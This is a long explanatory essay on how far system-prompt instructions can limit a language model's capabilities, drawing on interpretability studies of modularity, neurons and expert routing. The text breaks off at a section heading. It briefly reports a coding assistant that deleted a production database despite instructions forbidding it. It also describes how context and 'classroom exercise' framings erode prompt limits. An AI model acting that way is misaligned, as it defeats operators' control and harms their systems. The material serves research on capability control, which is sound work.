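# How reliably prompting constrains which capabilities a language model uses

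## What does it mean for a prompt to limit a capability?

Large language models are the neural networks behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A single model can usually write computer code, translate a letter, explain a tax form and plan a dinner. Companies that build products on these models often want only part of that range. A cooking app should discuss only cooking, and a tutoring program should give hints without revealing the solution. A researcher who tests forecasting methods may want answers that use no information from after 2020. The simplest way to set such a limit is to write an instruction in ordinary language and place it before the conversation. The instruction becomes part of the prompt, which is all the text the model receives before it produces its next output.

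Whether an instruction in a prompt limits the model depends on what counts as a limit. Here, a capability is something the model can do given at least some input, whether or not it does it with the current one. An instruction may stop the model from displaying a capability while leaving the capability intact.

### What a prompt changes and what it leaves alone

A language model takes in text and computes probabilities for what comes next. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook, illustrate this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The network computes a score for each: 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". A function called softmax raises the number e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives probabilities of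 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The program draws one word according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. An answer y of n tokens to a prompt x therefore has the probability

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

The network uses its weights, often many billions of numbers, at every step of this calculation. Training sets the weights, and they stay the same from one conversation to the next. The activations are the intermediate values the network computes as it turns a particular text into scores. A prompt changes the activations but not the weights.

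Fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model, changes the weights and is much of the reason models follow prompts. After its first round of training, a model predicts web text. It would treat "Do not discuss programming" as text to continue, perhaps with the next rule on a forum's list. Developers then train it on many examples of instructions paired with suitable responses, a kind of fine-tuning called instruction tuning. A chat assistant follows an instruction in its prompt because this training gave its weights a statistical tendency to produce such responses.

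A developer's standing instructions usually go into the system prompt, which software silently places before whatever the user types. The system prompt for Claude Opus 4 ran to 1,700 words, according to Jurafsky and Martin. The network receives the system prompt and the user's question as a single string, with special markers to show which part is which. The model gives the developer's instructions priority over the user's only if it has learned to do so.

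Anthropic, which develops Claude, calls the companies and individuals who build on its models "operators". According to its account of Claude's intended behaviour, operators usually address the model through the system prompt. They often do not watch conversations as they happen, so their instructions have to work without their supervision.

Operators still have good reasons to prefer prompting to fine-tuning. Because the rule is in the prompt, each operator or user can have a different one while sharing the same weights, and deleting the rule removes the limit. Anthropic's guide to prompting adds that fine-tuning can take hours or days and needs expensive hardware and labelled examples, whereas a new prompt shows its effect almost at once. People can read a prompt, and it usually keeps working when the provider updates the model. The guide also counts it as an advantage that prompting preserves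 the model's general knowledge, which fine-tuning can damage. This helps a company that wants a well-informed cooking assistant, but it also means that the assistant keeps its programming skill even if the company wants that skill removed.

*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls a capability latent if prompting or steering (direct adjustment of the activations) can bring it out, and absent if only training could supply it. A prompt can make a visible capability latent but not absent, because a different prompt can bring it back. The paper counts a capability as present only when the model performs above some baseline on average, across similar questions and small rewordings. That standard is sensible for showing that a model has a skill, but it suits keeping a skill hidden poorly, because then even one odd wording that brings the skill out matters.

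### The answer, the reasoning and the components

Suppose a system prompt tells a cooking assistant to answer questions about food and decline everything else. A user asks for a Python program that rescales a recipe from four people to fourteen. The assistant replies that it can help only with cooking and offers to rescale the recipe instead, so the instruction worked, judging by the answer.

A model may use a capability in its reasoning even when its answer shows no sign of it. Many models write a chain of thought, which is working text before the answer that the user often does not see. There the model might draft the whole program, then consider the operator's rule about food and write a polite refusal. The user would get no code, as the operator asked, but the model would still have made full use of its programming skill.

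A prompt might also limit a capability at the level of the network's components, such as neurons and attention heads (which move information from earlier positions in the text to the current one). It can't stop every component from responding to programming, because the network has to distinguish the Python request from the request for a rescaled recipe in order to refuse one and accept the other. How much happens beyond this recognition is an empirical question. The components that would write the program might stay inactive, or they might run and have a later stage override the result. It also matters whether programming has its own components, a property researchers call modularity. If the same components do the arithmetic in recipes and in programs, an instruction that silenced them would make the cooking answers worse too.

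The absence of a capability from a model's answer is no evidence that the capability is also absent from its reasoning, and we cannot tell much about the model's components from either. A model may also write correct code in its answer without any written reasoning about code, because a familiar task needs no working out.

Whether an operator needs to look beyond the model's answers depends on the purpose. The cooking company can mostly judge the prompt by the answers alone. The forecasting researcher needs more than that, because if a model is told to ignore everything after 2020, its knowledge of later events might still shift its estimates even if it never mentions them. That would ruin the experiment, even though every answer looked fine.

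The neuroscientist David Marr made a related division between what a system does, the procedure it uses, and the physical machinery that carries out the procedure. Holtzman and Tan apply this division to language models in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*. They argue that experiments with prompts are strongest on what the model does, that interpretability research, which examines a network's internals, is strongest on the machinery, and that both can study the procedure. Marr's levels match answer, reasoning and components only loosely, since a chain of thought is itself only text and may describe the real procedure badly. But they explain why even a large number of refusals cannot show what happened inside the model. Holtzman and Tan also observe that a model produces answers only when combined with a prompt and a method of choosing tokens. An operator's limit is a property of that whole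 combination, so it has to be measured again if the model, the prompt or the method changes.

### Conditioning, worked in odds

A prompt conditions the model, making some continuations more probable and others less, but it rules none of them out. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, because e raised to any power is positive, and the probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The Python program therefore keeps some probability under any system prompt. Jurafsky and Martin write that a model that samples its words "could also generate any token, just with smaller chances". Developers can reduce those chances by always taking the most likely token or by dropping the least likely ones. But these settings select tokens only by probability, whether the topic is cooking or code, so they favour code once the conversation has made it the likely continuation.

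The reweighting is easy to follow in odds. Under Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the evidence favours one side. In an invented example, a model with no instruction declines an off-topic question once for every four times it answers, so the odds of declining are 1 to 4. An instruction multiplies those odds by 400, raising them to 100 to 1. Later the user explains that the program is for a cookbook, mentions a deadline, and pastes in half the code. Together these details divide the odds by 200, leaving them at 1 to 2.

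| Text in the prompt | Effect on the odds | Odds of declining | Probability of declining |
|---|---|---|---|
| The off-topic question alone | none | 1:4 | 20% |
| With the instruction added | × 400 | 100:1 | about 99% |
| With the later text as well | ÷ 200 | 1:2 | about 33% |

In the last row, the instruction still multiplies the odds by 400, but other text has a stronger effect in the opposite direction. Without the instruction, the odds would be 1:800.

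The starting odds of refusal matter as much as the factor by which an instruction multiplies them. If a model by default answers a certain kind of question 400 times for every refusal, an instruction that multiplies the odds of refusal by 400 only brings them to 1:1, and the model still answers half the time. An operator who tests the instruction on questions the model was already inclined to decline will overestimate how reliable it is.

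An operator who watches only the percentage of requests refused also gets little warning that a prompt's limit is about to weaken sharply. If the odds that the model declines start at 100:1 and the conversation divides them by ten three times, the probability of declining falls from 99% to 91%, then to 50%, then to 9%. The three reductions in odds are equal in ratio, but the first lowers the probability by eight percentage points and the next two lower it by 41 each.

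Real models do show this pattern, at least in simple settings. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, took yes-or-no questions about personas that a model normally disowns, such as psychopathy, and filled the prompt with up to 128 examples answered in character. They then measured the probability that Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, would answer the next question in character as well. Their formula for the odds is

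log odds = b + γN^(1−α),

where b stands for the odds before any examples, N is the number of examples, and γ and α are constants fitted to the model. (Taking logarithms turns the multiplication of odds into addition.) The researchers also steered the activations directly, which adds one more term. Behaviour changed slowly at first, then fast, then levelled off, and the formula's predictions correlated with held-out results at 0.98. Without steering, the flip to the new persona comes at N = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α)), the point where the accumulated examples cancel the model's initial reluctance.

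The fit supports the idea that pieces of context add up as evidence, but it doesn't support the particular figures of 400 and 200. The experiments used examples instead of instructions, on models of seven to nine billion parameters with two possible behaviours, though a further test with three answer labels gave similar results. The exponent also corrects the simple additive picture, because evidence grew more slowly than the number of examples. The hundredth message in a long conversation therefore probably has less effect than the first.

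### Why small failure rates matter

A rule that holds for 99% of requests is still likely to fail at least once over many requests. If failures are independent, the chance of at least one in n requests is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which passes one half at 69 requests and reaches about 87% at 200. To keep that chance below 1% over 200 requests, the operator would need a failure rate of roughly one in 20,000.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) give each request i its own probability pᵢ of producing the unwanted behaviour, so the chance of at least one failure across n requests is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). They found many requests with small but non-zero probabilities. Even a request that the model nearly always refuses may succeed if someone repeats it often enough.

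Ordinary tests are too small to catch rare failures. Jones and colleagues note that evaluation sets contain hundreds or thousands of requests, while deployed models handle billions a day. A rule that fails 1% of the time has about a 37% chance of passing a test of 100 independent requests without a failure. Jones and colleagues instead estimate the probability of failure for each test request, even where no failure occurred, and extrapolate from the highest estimates. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst case among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That is a large improvement on a test that only reports no failures, but a factor of ten is still a wide margin for anyone who has to guarantee a failure rate.

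Failures may not be independent, however. Suppose the 1% consists of one wording in a hundred that always gets through, while the other 99 never do. A user who sends one randomly chosen wording 200 times then has a 99% chance of seeing no failure, but a user who finds the bad wording gets through every time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. An average success rate cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on particular tasks from one that fails at random. The operator would prefer predictable failures, because somebody can find and patch them.

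Failures also differ in how much harm they do. A recipe assistant that writes a Python function harms nobody, but Rabanser and colleagues cite a Replit coding assistant that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. They score safety as one minus the product of a violation's probability and its expected severity. They keep that score out of their overall average because averaging would make an agent look excellent if it behaved safely 99% of the time and caused a catastrophe the other 1%.

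### Conditions that no opening text can state

One objection is that a prompt states the wrong condition. The operator wants the whole text to have a certain property, such as containing no code or never involving violence. A prompt only specifies that particular tokens appear at particular positions. "Never write code" conditions the model on the presence of those three words, and some plausible continuations of them include code. No opening passage is equivalent to "this text never involves violence", because that condition covers the whole text, most of which does not exist yet.

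If a prompt tells a model that a chess game beginning 1. e4 follows, the model can produce chess fairly well. This suggests that prompts fall short only by degree, and that better prompts might narrow the gap. Prompt tuning, in which an optimiser searches for the most effective prefix, has matched fine-tuning on large models, but it gives this view only limited support. The optimiser searches over arbitrary vectors, most of which correspond to no word, so no operator could type the result. It also uses the same method of gradual numerical adjustment that trains weights. Still, the vectors enter the network where a prompt would, so part of the trouble may lie in people's skill at writing prompts.

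The objection is right about exact conditions, and the reply is right about approximate ones. An exact ban on code would reduce its probability to zero, whereas a prompt only makes it low. A filter that recognises code without error can enforce the exact ban by discarding any answer that contains code and having the model try again. If the model already follows the instruction 99% of the time, this takes about one extra attempt per hundred answers. If the model rarely produces the required property, the number of attempts soon becomes impractical.

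Fine-tuning can directly target a property of the whole text. One standard form moves the model from p(y) towards a new distribution proportional to p(y) × e^(r(y)/β), where r(y) is a score for the complete text and β sets how closely training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. This also reweights the original probabilities, and with finite scores it reduces no text's probability to exactly zero. It is hard to know in advance how the learned preference will carry over to unfamiliar situations. The advantage of fine-tuning is that it can use any property that people can judge and that the original model shows often enough for training to find.

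### Capability control as a separate goal

If prompts only shift probabilities, they cannot enforce an absolute ban. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that capability control should be a separate goal from alignment, the effort to make models follow human intentions and values. They reason that what an aligned model should do depends on who is asking and why, and that attackers exploit this by presenting a harmful request as a classroom exercise. They define capability control as imposing prohibitions that apply in every context. For example, they argue that no user, honest or hostile, should be able to get detailed guidance on making human pathogens more lethal.

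A system prompt falls well short of that standard. Siddiqui and colleagues call it essential to every frontier deployment, but easy to bypass and unable to give any deterministic assurance. They distinguish suppression, which hides a capability, from removal, which erases it, and warn that many methods advertised as removal only suppress. They propose combining controls on the training data, the weights and the software around the model.

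Siddiqui and colleagues consider the objection that a fully aligned model would need no separate bans. They answer that alignment relies on judging context, which attackers can manipulate, so hard limits are also necessary. This is persuasive for existing models, but less so for a fully aligned one, which would presumably see through the classroom story. A different objection holds that knowledge in large models is too interconnected to remove one dangerous part without damaging general reasoning. Siddiqui and colleagues concede much of this, and also that a model might reassemble a deleted capability from harmless facts. They reply that making extraction harder still stops most attackers, who have limited resources.

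The cooking assistant falls outside their definition. The cooking company wants a conditional limit that holds firmly in its own product without removing programming from the model, since another operator may be selling a coding tutor that runs on the same weights. A prompt is a natural tool for that. One failure in a hundred requests may be tolerable for the cooking assistant, but it would not be for pathogen instructions, so the case for controls beyond the prompt is strong there.

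## Are capabilities held in separate parts of the network?

An instruction to stick to cooking could leave a model's programming components idle without affecting the rest of the network only if some components are used just for programming. The network's modularity therefore limits what even a well-worded prompt could do inside it.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of several dozen layers. Each layer contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block. Unlike the heads, the MLP block processes each position in the text separately. The inner units of an MLP block are called neurons. Each neuron computes a number called its activation, multiplies a fixed pattern by that number, and adds the result to a running total that later layers take as input. A fairly small model has about a thousand heads and several hundred thousand neurons. To find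 out which heads or neurons a skill depends on, researchers mostly use ablation. They disable a component or replace its output, then see which abilities get worse.

### Cutting coding out of a model

In an early experiment from 2023, a researcher tried to remove coding ability from Meta's OPT and Galactica models while keeping their other text skills, and also to remove those other skills while keeping coding. The researcher compared how each neuron behaved on code and on general text, deleted the neurons most specific to code, and repeated the process until little of the model was left. After each round, the researcher tested how well the model still predicted the next token in code and in general text.

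Plotting one skill against the other after each deletion gives a path. The path is diagonal if each deletion hurts both skills equally, and it follows two sides of a rectangle if coding disappears completely before the other skill suffers. The area under the path gives a separability score, from 0% for the diagonal to 100% for the rectangle. Larger models scored about 65 to 75% and smaller ones about 45 to 65%. Scores for separating Python from other programming languages were much lower, at 20 to 35% in the larger models and at most 20% in the smaller ones.

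A score of 70% does not mean that 70% of the coding neurons do nothing else. Predicting the next token of a code file is also a weak proxy for writing a program. In addition, the method picked neurons by how they respond to code, but a neuron can respond strongly to code without affecting what the model writes. Later work tried to fix this flaw.

### How attribution patching works

To measure a neuron's influence, researchers start with two prompts that differ in one respect and need different next words. "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". Let L be the network's score for "are" minus its score for "is". The exact procedure is to run both prompts, copy one neuron's activation from one run into the other, and record how much L changes. This takes a separate run for every neuron, and a large model has more than a million.

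Attribution patching estimates all of these effects at once. The researcher runs both prompts and stores every neuron's activation, then uses calculus to work backwards from L and find how sensitive it is to a small change in each one. This sensitivity is the gradient. The score of neuron i is

attributionᵢ = (zᵢ(original) − zᵢ(alternative)) × ∂L/∂zᵢ,

where zᵢ is the neuron's activation. Suppose, as an invented example, that a neuron has an activation of 3.0 on "keys" and 0.5 on "key", and that each extra unit of activation raises L by 0.2. Its score is 2.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. Another neuron might differ by 4.0 between the two prompts but have a gradient of zero. It registers the plural and has no effect on the verb, so its score is zero.

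The formula approximates L as a linear function of each activation. Networks aren't linear over large changes, so the scores are only estimates, and a careful study checks them with ablation.

### Four domains in six models

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of this kind in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They tested whether models divide their work as the human brain does, where different networks of regions support language, formal reasoning, reasoning about physical objects and reasoning about other people. They gave six open models, with 24 to 123 billion weights, 46 tasks across these four domains. The tasks included subject-verb agreement, adding three numbers, judging whether an object floats, and judging how somebody feels after losing a competition.

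For each task, they added up each neuron's attribution scores over all the examples and kept the top 0.1% of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. They compared these lists using the Jaccard index, which is the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Tasks in the same domain overlapped by 12.9% on average, and tasks in different domains by 3.0%.

The ablation replaced the activations of one task's top neurons while the model worked on a second task. The replacement activations came from an alternative version of the second task with a different correct answer. Accuracy fell by 25.9% when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5% when they came from different domains.

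| Domain | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy loss within domain | Accuracy loss in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4% | 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9% | 2.0% |

All six models showed the pattern, although the ablation result for social reasoning on its own was not statistically significant. Vocabulary is unlikely to explain the divisions among the three kinds of reasoning, even though social tasks mention people and physical tasks mention objects. Han and colleagues ran the same analysis on GPT-2, an old model that represents such words but cannot do the reasoning tasks, and found a division between language and everything else but none among the three kinds of reasoning.

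This is good evidence that the domains differ in the neurons they use, but much weaker evidence for modules in the sense of self-contained parts. Two lists of equal length with a Jaccard index of 12.9% share only about 23% of their members, so more than three quarters of the top neurons for one task are missing from the list for a typical other task in the same domain. Across domains, the lists share about 6% of their members, compared with about 0.1% for two random lists of this length, so the domains are far from independent.

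The separation is also weaker when the lists include more neurons. With the top 5% of neurons instead of the top 0.1%, overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them. Han and colleagues repeated the ablation at that setting on one model, Qwen2.5-32B, and damage to other domains rose from about 2% to nearly 17%. The most influential neurons are fairly specialised, but several domains share a much larger set of lower-ranked neurons.

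The size of the loss also depends on the type of ablation. Activations from the alternative version push the model towards a particular wrong answer, which is harsher than setting the neurons to zero. When Han and colleagues zeroed the same neurons in Qwen2.5-32B, the loss within formal reasoning was 6.2%, compared with 32.9% under the harsher method. Within physical reasoning it was 3.7%, compared with 14.9%. The contrast between domains remained, but the model kept most of its skill. Zeroing is the closer comparison for someone who wants a prompt to disable a skill, because an instruction that made those neurons inactive would do so without introducing false information.

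The boundaries are awkward for the cooking company as well. Han and colleagues count arithmetic and code as one domain because the same brain network supports both, and tasks in mathematics and in code did draw on many of the same neurons. An instruction that somehow quieted the whole formal-reasoning group would stop the assistant from writing Python and also from rescaling a recipe for fourteen people. (The code tasks only asked for the output of short functions, so the neurons for writing programs may differ somewhat.)

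### Do the same parts recur from one example to the next?

Adding up neurons' scores over a thousand arithmetic problems can produce a tidy list of neurons even if each problem uses mostly different ones. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us*, therefore examined circuits, small sets of components that together produce some behaviour, in single examples. They argue that a circuit should be consistent, meaning it recurs across examples of its task, and specific, meaning it differs from the circuits of unrelated tasks.

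One study covered six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and school science questions, in five models of two to four billion parameters. The researchers selected the 10% of units with the highest attribution scores on each of 1,000 examples per task, and defined the task's circuit as the units selected in at least half of the examples. They did this once with whole attention heads and MLP blocks as the units, and once with individual neurons.

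The same attention heads and MLP blocks recurred reliably across examples of a task. In the median case, the task's circuit included 88.6% of the units that mattered in a given example. But the circuits were barely specific to their tasks. Zeroing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than zeroing another task's circuit. Circuits for different tasks had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.56, mostly because they contained the same MLP blocks.

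The result for neurons was the opposite. Removing a task's own neuron circuit lowered its score by 29.4 points more than removing another task's circuit did. But the task's own circuit included a median of only 3.9% of the neurons that mattered in a given example.

A single MLP block contains thousands of neurons, so two tasks can depend on the same block but use different neurons inside it. This explains the low specificity of the larger units. The low recurrence of neurons is harder to reconcile with Han and colleagues' findings, but the two results may be compatible. If the top 10% of neurons matter in an example and 3.9% of those recur, the recurring neurons make up about 0.4% of the whole network, which is more than the 0.1% that Han and colleagues examined. Each task may therefore use a small set of specialised neurons and a far larger set that changes with the example. This is a guess,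 because the studies used different models and tasks. If it is right, an instruction to avoid programming would have to suppress a partly different set of neurons for each request.

The circuit found for a task also depends heavily on the method used to find it. Li and Subramani repeated the work with a second attribution technique and found the same contrast between large and small units. But for the same task, the two techniques' circuits of heads and blocks overlapped by only 0.23, less than the circuits the first technique found for two different tasks.

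Li and Subramani found one exception to the lack of specificity. When they removed the heads and blocks that were in the addition circuit but not in another task's, the model lost 95% of its accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

### Five heads and a collapse in mathematics

Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, found the same thing for mathematics on a larger scale, and without attribution scores. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads. Testing them one at a time takes 1,024 evaluations of the model, and picking the five most damaging heads one after another takes 5,120. Bair and colleagues instead switched off a random subset, measured accuracy, and repeated this 100 times or so with other subsets. They then solved

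y = Φx + ε,

in which y lists the measured accuracies, Φ records which heads were off in each run, x holds the unknown effect of each head, and ε is noise. A penalty in the fitting procedure pushes most entries of x to zero, on the assumption that only a few heads matter for any one skill.

Switching off the five heads with the largest effects lowered scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 23 to 60 percentage points across six models. Scores on four general benchmarks fell by about one point. The effect on code depended heavily on the model. Switching off five heads lowered Qwen-2.5-3B's score on a Python benchmark by 49 points, but Llama-3.1-8B's by only 12.

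In Llama-3.1-8B, two of the five heads accounted for most of the loss in mathematics. Earlier research had found that one attends to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. Without them the model cannot retrieve the numbers it needs to add, so it fails at arithmetic no matter where in the network the rest of the calculation happens. Bair and colleagues call such heads "necessary, but not sufficient". When they kept the task's heads and disabled most of the others, performance was poor.

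Li and Subramani's finding that heads and blocks are not specific came from a different kind of test. They removed large sets of units, including entire MLP blocks, whereas Bair and colleagues removed five heads picked for the damage they cause. Bair and colleagues also excluded heads they call universal, whose removal harms nearly everything. Removing one such head in the second layer of Llama-3.1-8B lowered scores by 81 points in mathematics, 63 in code and 38 on the general benchmarks. Excluding universal heads is reasonable in a search for specialised parts, but it means that the clean separation was found only among heads that remained after those with broad effects were left out.

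They had less success locating hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In Llama-3.1-8B they found only weak localisation. In two smaller models, disabling a single attention head lowered scores on the hazardous-knowledge test to 25%, the level expected from guessing, but it did the same on a test of general knowledge. Both tests are multiple-choice, so the head apparently helps the model answer questions in that format, and the hazardous knowledge may have remained intact.

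### Neurons that every task needs

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, looked for neurons that different capabilities share. They gave each model four prompts, one each on general knowledge, mathematics, code and multilingual work, and selected the neurons that were among the most active on all four. Their definition of "neuron" is broader than the other studies' and includes single channels inside the attention heads. These "keystone neurons" usually made up less than 0.2% of the total, and the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B had 90.

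Switching off the 90 keystone neurons reduced the model's score to zero on all four benchmarks. Switching off 90 random neurons had little effect, with accuracy on the general-knowledge test falling from 71.3% to 70.6%. Different sets of prompts led to largely the same keystone neurons. Holding these neurons at their average activation did as much damage as setting them to zero, so the model's performance depends on how their activations vary from token to token.

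A score of zero on a multiple-choice test is worse than guessing, which suggests that the damaged models stopped producing usable answers. It is little evidence of where their knowledge was. In Qwen3-8B, scores on every benchmark fell to zero while the model's prediction of ordinary text became only moderately worse. The keystone neurons are therefore better evidence of basic machinery that many tasks share than of a store of general ability. Either way, the cooking assistant uses some of the same machinery to write a recipe as to write a Python program, and no prompt could turn that machinery off without ruining both.

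### Do single neurons mix unrelated concepts?

All this neuron-level work assumes that a neuron is a sensible unit to count. For several years many researchers doubted that, because they had found neurons that respond to apparently unrelated things. The best-known example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation, superposition, was that a network with more concepts than neurons packs several unrelated concepts into each neuron. If so, separating capabilities neuron by neuron would not work, because silencing the neurons for code would also silence the other concepts packed into them. Many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, additional networks trained to break activations down into cleaner units.

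In 2026 opinion began to shift back. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, showed that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with the units from sparse autoencoders. Nick Cammarata made the strongest claim in October, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire. Cammarata had helped to establish the older view and now thinks it rested on misread evidence. Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B treated each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of these halves have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. Much of the apparent mixing arises because a neuron's job expands during training. One neuron that first detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it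 yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

Cammarata says the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the auditor includes, and the essay is presented as a working hypothesis. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought it was little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised a report in MIT Technology Review. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings are understood by anyone.

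More systematic evidence came in November from Shone and Dunlap (2026), *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme. They looked at both what activates a neuron and what it contributes to the output, and found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Their opening example is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that promotes the word "John" both when the question is about the author of the fourth Gospel and when it is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program.

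That neuron has a clear meaning, but more than one subject uses it. An operator who switched it off to keep a model off the topic of hacking would also make the model somewhat worse at Bible study. Even if Cammarata is entirely right, clean neurons would only make it easier to see which capabilities use which neurons. Many neurons would turn out to serve several capabilities, so the capabilities would still not be separate. Shone and Dunlap also report that making a model get one fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although the neurons involved mostly represent concepts related to that fact.

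In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) zeroed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. This model is a mixture of experts, with many alternative MLP blocks and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The 92.2% refers to neurons in the blocks the router had chosen. So most of the network is already doing very little at any one moment, without any instruction to limit what it uses.

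*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply, tested how general this is. It allowed the same 2.9% rise in error in 23 open models and counted the neurons each one had to keep. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. These counts don't show whether the active neurons are grouped by skill, because a different 20% might be active at each word, even within the same recipe.

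### From damage to control

The evidence supports the view that capabilities are partly separated within the network, to varying degrees. Broad domains depend on partly different neurons, especially among the most influential ones, and arithmetic depends on a few attention heads that do narrow jobs. These specialized parts all rely on components that every task uses, and these studies found no self-contained part that does programming. Developers can train networks to be more modular, but the models that operators usually prompt were not trained this way.

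Even if programming ability were held in a completely separate module, that would not show that a prompt can switch it off. In an ablation experiment, a researcher who has already located the neurons overrides their activity directly. An instruction, by contrast, is only more text for the same network to process, so it can suppress a neuron only if training happened to produce a way for that text to do so. Similarly, a brain injury can destroy reading and leave speech intact, yet people who can read find it almost impossible to look at a road sign and obey a request not to read it.

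Another limit of ablation is that it shows only that a skill fails without certain parts of the network. To isolate cooking, an operator would need the cooking parts to work well with the rest turned off. Bair and colleagues ran the only direct test of this kind covered here, keeping a task's own heads and disabling most others, and it went badly.

In Han and colleagues' experiments, the problem itself activated the matching neurons, so a sum activated the neurons for sums. A user's request for a Python program would presumably activate the neurons that handle code, and the operator's rule about food would have to counteract that. Ablation cannot show whether the rule suppresses those neurons or only changes the reply. To find out, researchers have to give the model the same request with and without the rule and compare the activations.

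## How does an instruction change what the network computes?

Many transformers are dense, meaning they apply every weight to every token. Suppose the cooking company adds "Discuss only food" to the system prompt of a dense model, and a user then asks for a Python program. For each token of the request, each layer multiplies the activations by the same matrices it would have used without the instruction, so the instruction doesn't switch off any part of the network. A neuron's activation may fall close to zero and add almost nothing to later layers, but the computer still does the multiplication, and the next token may make the neuron active again.

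An instruction can act only by changing activations. It can affect how the network processes the user's request only through the attention heads, because the MLP blocks process each position separately. All computation after the heads then uses the changed activations.

### Does an instruction choose the experts?

Mixture-of-experts models leave some weights unused for each token, because their routers send the token to only a few of the alternative MLP blocks, called experts. Each layer of Qwen3.5-35B, for instance, has 256 experts to pick from and uses eight for each token, plus one that always runs. An instruction not to program might in principle steer tokens away from experts that specialise in code.

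In a mixture-of-experts model, the router multiplies a token's current activations by a learned matrix to get a score for each expert, and the experts with the highest scores run. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) explains that two tokens with similar activations must therefore go to similar experts. The router has no separate input for the instruction, so an instruction can change which experts run only if earlier layers have already used it to change the token's activations.

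Wang and colleagues also came close to measuring how much an instruction matters. They gave Ling-mini, an instruction-tuned model, pairs of prompts that asked for the same thing in different ways. One pair asked for the same concept in plain and in mathematical language, and another asked for competition problems to be solved in different languages. While processing the prompts, the model used nearly the same experts for both prompts in a pair. Some of this overlap is unsurprising, since paired prompts presumably share many of their words. Once the model began to write, expert use stayed similar for some pairs and diverged sharply for others, and expert use during the prompt did not predict which pairs would diverge. Wang and colleagues plot these similarities but do not give a summary number.

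Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?*, found a sharper separation in OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which can reason at low, medium or high effort. They recorded which experts the model used at the marker that opens the final answer. This token was the same in every run, yet the experts in use separated the three effort settings with less than 1% mixing. But the model had already written its reasoning by that point, and the reasoning differs with the setting, so the experts may have reflected that text more than the setting itself.

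Changes in the surrounding text alone can shift the experts a good deal. Hayashi, Mukunoki and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation*, had Qwen3.5-35B write 851 C programs from a single prompt and compared the experts behind identical tokens in different programs. When two programs compiled to the same machine instructions, the Jaccard overlap was 0.649, which corresponds to roughly six shared experts out of eight. When they compiled to different instructions, it was 0.483, or about five out of eight. Chance would give 0.016. (The prompt also told the model not to write comments, and some of the programs contained comments anyway.)

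Avinash (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Routing Signatures in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, compared how a model used its experts on whole prompts about code, mathematics, stories and facts. Expert use was more similar within a category (0.84) than across categories (0.62). This is weaker evidence about instructions, because the 80 prompts differed in content as well as task, and the study covered one small model.

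None of these experiments tests a prohibition, so we can't tell from them how far a rule against code would move a Python request to other experts. Even a large shift would be hard to interpret. *RouterInterp* (2026) reports that the features that best predict the use of a single expert fall into about 11 unrelated clusters, so avoiding one expert means losing several unrelated things. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) reports that different subjects also activate largely different neurons inside the experts they share. Which experts ran is therefore a poor guide to which skills the model used.

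### One attention head with a prefix

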